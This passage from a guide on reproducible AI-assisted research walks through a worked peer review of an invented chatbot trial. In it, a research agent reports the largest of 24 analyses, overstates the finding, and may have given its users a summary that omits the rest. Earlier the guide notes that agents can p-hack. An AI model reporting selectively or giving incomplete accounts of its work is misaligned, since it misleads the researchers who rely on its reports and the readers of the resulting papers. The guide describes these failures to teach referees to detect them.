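A first test with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a second on new data with p = 0.04 gives 2.5. Their product is 12.5, below the 20 required for a 5% error rate. A third test with p = 0.03 gives 2.9 and brings the product to 36. The agent can decide after each test whether to run another, and the error rate stays at or below 5% as long as it counts every test.

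Fa and Culjak report that POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER works only on existing databases, and they argue that new experiments are still necessary.

An agent trying to refute a claim can p-hack too. If it runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level, a sound claim will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. It can also choose an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect, as one of the vitamin D agents did. The agent should therefore list its checks in advance and report all of the results with confidence intervals.

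### Disclosure, code and logs

*Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration, and in 2026 Vaccaro was still asking conferences and journals to encourage it. Rules on AI use, code and logs differ between venues and change often. A team should read its venue's rules before the work starts, because it can't supply a log it never saved.

A useful disclosure covers the model, the prompts and every run, including the discarded ones. Journals could also ask authors to mark each number with the file and passage it came from, so a program can check it. Dong tested such a check on reports with planted errors. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, so the two checks work best together.

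Logs can contain patients' records, passwords or confidential text, so some authors are reluctant to publish them. These authors can instead deposit the full log in a restricted archive and publish an edited copy with a hash of the original. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. By recomputing the hash, an investigator can later confirm that the archived log is the one the authors had at submission.

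### Costs, and how much to ask for

Researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects but still recommend it, according to *Reproducibility*. Large institutions have data managers who can withhold a file, but a doctoral student may have only a supervisor to do this. Preregistration allows exploratory work, but a journal that treats such work as second-rate will discourage it.

A vague plan imposes these burdens with little benefit. For example, the plan "We will estimate the effect of training on employment, with suitable controls" would permit all 24 specifications in the earlier multiverse analysis. The best remedy is to file the plan as a program that already runs on made-up data. An agent can write one in minutes, which also reduces the burden on a small team.

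The requirements should depend on what people will do with the result. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

| Use of the result | What to require |
|---|---|
| Class project or first look at a dataset | Saved prompts and logs, and the label "exploratory" |
| Ordinary paper | Number of runs, working code, a source for every number, and a dated plan for any claim to have tested a prediction |
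| Finding that others will build on | The plan as a program in a public registry, a log of changes, and held-out data opened once |
| Decision about policy, medicine or safety | A Registered Report or new data, an independent attempt to break the claim, and replays if an agent chose the analysis |

Replays need the original model, so authors should run them before the company that provides it withdraws it.

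## A worked review of one paper

Many papers reach a referee without a registered plan or held-out data. This section reviews an invented paper of this kind, so that readers can follow its numbers from start to finish.

A college randomly chose 200 of its 400 first-year students to get access to a tutoring chatbot for a term. The authors gave the data to a research agent with the prompt "Write up the main finding on whether the chatbot helps students." The agent wrote in its abstract, "We show that AI tutoring substantially improves learning, with a retention gain of 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.046, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.396)." The authors did not file a plan, but supplied the data, code, prompt and run log.

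### Do the numbers hold?

With 200 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.10 standard deviations. The reported difference is two standard errors from zero, which gives the stated p-value and interval. The log also contains the run that produced them.

One smaller number fails the GRIM test. According to the paper, the 25 chatbot users with the lowest entry grades rated the chatbot 3.47 on average, on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5. That average is impossible, because a total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48.

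The files show that six of the 25 students skipped the question and the other 19 gave ratings that add up to 66, for a mean of 3.47. The reported mean is correct, but the sample size should have been stated as 19. A referee who had called the mean fabricated would have been wrong.

### How was the analysis chosen?

After removing reruns, the referee counts 24 specifications in the log, combining four outcomes, three samples and two sets of controls. All 24 matter because the prompt didn't specify an outcome. The median estimate is 0.08 standard deviations. Twenty of the estimates are positive, but only the reported one is significant, and it is the largest. If the chatbot had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive among 24 tests could be as high as 71%.

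The m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among defensible analyses, is 2/24 = 0.083. This is the lowest two-sided value possible with 24 specifications, so it adds no information beyond the estimate being the largest of the 24. Miao and colleagues also allow a one-sided version when a paper's authors predicted the direction of their claim in advance, which would give 1/24 = 0.042. The referee shouldn't treat 0.042 as a pass and 0.083 as a failure, and should instead ask for a chart of all 24 estimates.

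A replay says more, because it tests whether the agent's choice depended on the result. At the editor's request, the authors rerun the agent on random samples of 150 students. Gunsilius and colleagues used samples of similar size, 150 out of 410 restaurants, for the minimum-wage data. The agent picks the same analysis in 120 of 400 replays where its result looks at least as favourable as the reported one, and in 51 of 400 where it doesn't. The selection multiplier is therefore

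0.30 / (0.046 × 0.30 + 0.954 × 0.1275) = 2.2,

and the corrected p-value is 0.046 × 2.2 = 0.10. The original p-value favoured an effect by at most 2.6 to 1, and the corrected one favours it by at most 1.6 to 1. With p = 0.046, any multiplier above 1.09 would have been enough to lose significance.

The replay doesn't correct the confidence interval. Gunsilius and colleagues note that their method could in principle produce a corrected one, with more computation. Until someone does that, the interval from 0.004 to 0.396 needs a note that it doesn't account for how the agent chose the analysis.

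### What did the study measure?

The methods section defines "retention gain" as the score on one ten-question quiz, which students took on the last day of tutoring. Retention normally means remembering something later, and measuring a gain requires an earlier score. The quiz measures neither retention nor gain, so the paper should call the outcome "quiz score".

The standard deviation of the scores was two questions, so a difference of 0.20 standard deviations is 0.4 of a question. A randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen student from the other group about 56% of the time. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a difference this small is hard to call substantial.

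The quiz estimate may well be too high. If the true effect were 0.08, the study would have had 13% power, and any significant positive estimate would have been at least 0.196, almost two and a half times the true effect. The median suggests that the quiz result is unusually favourable, but it isn't a better estimate of the effect on the quiz, because it mixes four outcomes.

The causal verb is fine, because the college assigned access at random. "Learning" is too broad. One of the four outcomes was an end-of-term exam, which comes closer to what most readers mean by learning, but the paper leaves it out. In the log, the exam difference for all 400 students is 0.06, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.26.

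### Six points from an LLM reviewer

Publishers differ on whether referees may use such a tool. Karger bars its referees from putting any part of a submission into a language model (*Rethinking Peer Review in the AI Era*, 2025). Elsevier allows some use. Panda's *Using AI in peer review with confidence* gives reviewers a sample disclosure covering the tool, the reason for using it and the referee's full responsibility for the report.

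This journal allows the tool, which raises six points:

| Point raised | What the referee finds | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The methods section describes an exam, but the paper gives no exam results | True, and the results are in the log | Yes |
| The paper concludes that weaker students learned most, but its only evidence is that they rated the chatbot highly | True, and the log contains no test of this | Yes |
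| The p-value should be 0.023 | That is the one-sided value, and the paper correctly reports a two-sided test | No |
| The paper never shows that the groups were similar at the start | The appendix has a table | No |
| The main figure exaggerates the effect by cutting off the axis | The axis starts at zero | No |
| A cited study does not exist | It exists under a slightly different title | No |

The point about weaker students is new to the referee, who had checked the 3.47 but had not considered what the paper used it for. The other four points would have wasted the authors' time and made the report less credible.

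### The rewritten claim and the requests

The referee suggests this replacement for the abstract's main claim:

"In a randomised trial at one college, first-year students with access to a tutoring chatbot answered an average of 0.4 more questions correctly (0.20 standard deviations) on a ten-question quiz than those without it. A research agent chose this analysis from 24, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for that choice (p = 0.10). On the end-of-term exam, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.14 to 0.26)."

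The new version doesn't claim that the chatbot fails, since the exam interval still includes a useful effect.

Guidance on the rest of the report comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for its member journals and publishers. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) asks referees to separate the work a paper needs to support its claims from work that would only strengthen or extend it. Here the essential requests are:

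1. Replace the main claim, and change the title and conclusion to match.
2. Show all 24 estimates in one chart, and explain how the reported one was chosen.
3. Report the exam result in the main text.
4. Say how many times anyone ran the agent on these data, and whether all the logs survive.
5. Replace "retention gain" with "quiz score".
6. Correct the sample size for the mean rating, and remove the conclusion about weaker students.

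A larger trial is optional. Detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80% power would take about 2,500 students per group, and delaying a paper on 400 students for that would be unreasonable.

The referee recommends major revision because the trial is sound and the authors can fix every fault with the data they have. The revised paper would honestly report an inconclusive result, and the editor can decide whether the journal publishes those. COPE asks that the recommendation fit the comments, so the referee shouldn't send the authors a friendly list of small changes while privately telling the editor that the paper is worthless.

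### Wording a doubt

The log shows that the agent reported the largest of 24 estimates, but not what the authors knew. They may never have opened the log, and the agent may have given them a confident summary that left out the other 23. They are still responsible for the paper, but a referee who writes "the authors p-hacked" is making a claim about their conduct that the log can't support.

It is safer to write sentences that would be true whatever the explanation:

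| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "The authors p-hacked their main result." | "The log contains 24 specifications, and the reported one has the largest estimate. Please explain how it was chosen and show the others." |
| "The mean of 3.47 is fabricated." | "Whole-number ratings from 25 students can't average 3.47. How many students answered?" |
| "The authors hid the exam results." | "The methods section describes an exam. Please report the result." |
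| "This is obviously AI slop." | "The abstract says 'learning', but the outcome is one quiz. Please name the quiz." |

The sentences on the right are also more useful, because each gives evidence of a problem and something the authors can do about it. In its guidelines, COPE likewise asks for specific criticism with evidence and warns against unfounded accusations.

Suppose the log had contained no run that produced the headline result, or the college had no record of the trial. The referee should then send the evidence to the editor and take no further action. COPE tells referees not to investigate suspected misconduct on their own unless the journal asks for more help. Recomputing a p-value or reading a supplied log is part of ordinary reviewing, but phoning the college to check that the students exist would be an investigation. COPE also advises referees to find out at the start whether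 the journal expects them to review raw data.

A COPE flowchart sets out what the editor does when a referee suspects fabricated data. The editor asks for evidence if the referee hasn't given any, may consult another referee, and then explains the concerns to the author without making direct accusations. If the author gives no satisfactory answer, the editor can ask the author's institution to investigate. If the institution clears the author, the editor apologises and the review continues. COPE's *Inappropriate Image manipulation in a published article* (2024) also instructs the editor to avoid direct accusations, and to copy in every author. Copying in every author would help with a paper by an agent, since the person who ran the agent may not be the one who answers the journal's letters.

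This approach works because editors don't need to prove intent. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors, and sometimes publishers, judge whether a paper is credible, while institutions judge whether its authors meant to deceive. An editor who is confident an article is unreliable can retract it without waiting for the institution. COPE's new Code of Conduct, published in summer 2026, has no separate rule on AI. Ridgway said this was partly deliberate because specific references would soon be out of date, and that general principles such as transparency and accountability apply instead.

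### If the authors supply no log

Without the log, the referee would not know the count of 24, the median or the exam result, and could not explain the impossible mean. The referee could still see from the paper that it coins a term, uses the word "substantially", draws an unsupported conclusion about weaker students and leaves out the exam.

The verdict on the main claim changes from "the evidence does not support this" to "readers cannot tell whether the evidence supports this". Many authors don't know they should save a log, so a missing one isn't a sign of guilt. The referee could write: "With p = 0.046, even a slight tendency to choose the analysis for its result would make the finding non-significant. Please supply the log or other evidence that the analysis was fixed in advance." The request should go through the editor, since COPE tells referees not to contact authors without the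 journal's permission.

If the log no longer exists, a multiverse analysis of the chatbot trial's data can still show whether the quiz result is typical, though not how the original agent came to choose it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which covers 324 papers, bars the agents that rebuild and review the data from running a regression of any outcome on the treatment, and a journal could ask for the same safeguard here. A replay is also possible without a log if the authors still have the prompt, the agent's settings and the final program.

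The recommendation remains major revision, provided the authors supply either a log or data. If they can supply neither, the referee should advise against publishing the result as a tested finding, though it could still appear as an exploratory difference on one quiz.

### If the referee has one hour

An hour is enough to find the main problem if the referee starts with quick checks that could overturn the headline:

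| Minutes | Check | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Copy out the main claim and mark its words for cause, size and scope | "Substantially" and "learning" need support |
| 5 | Recompute the main p-value and the means of small groups | The p-value is right, but 3.47 is impossible |
| 10 | Look up how the paper defines its main outcome | "Retention gain" is one quiz score |
| 10 | Compare the outcomes in the methods section with those in the results | The exam is missing |
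| 15 | Count the specifications in the log and see where the reported one ranks | It is the largest of 24 |
| 15 | Write the report | |

The referee checks the coined term earlier than in the full review because looking up its definition takes minutes and may show that the headline claim is about something else. The referee skips the replay and the LLM reviewer. Checking four false alarms would take time better spent on the log. If there is no log, the referee can spend those 15 minutes comparing the code with the methods section.

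The referee again recommends major revision but, without a corrected p-value, can't say that the result loses significance. The referee should write that the reported estimate is the largest of 24 and ask the authors to run the replays.

COPE asks referees who haven't reviewed a whole manuscript to say which parts they assessed. Here the referee could write: "I checked the main result, its definition and the number of analyses in the log. I did not rerun the code, compare it with the methods section or trace the other numbers." The editor can then ask someone else to check the rest. Stating what was checked matters even more when a short review finds nothing wrong. A referee can sometimes show within an hour that a claim lacks support, but recommending acceptance takes longer because the code must also be compared with the paper.
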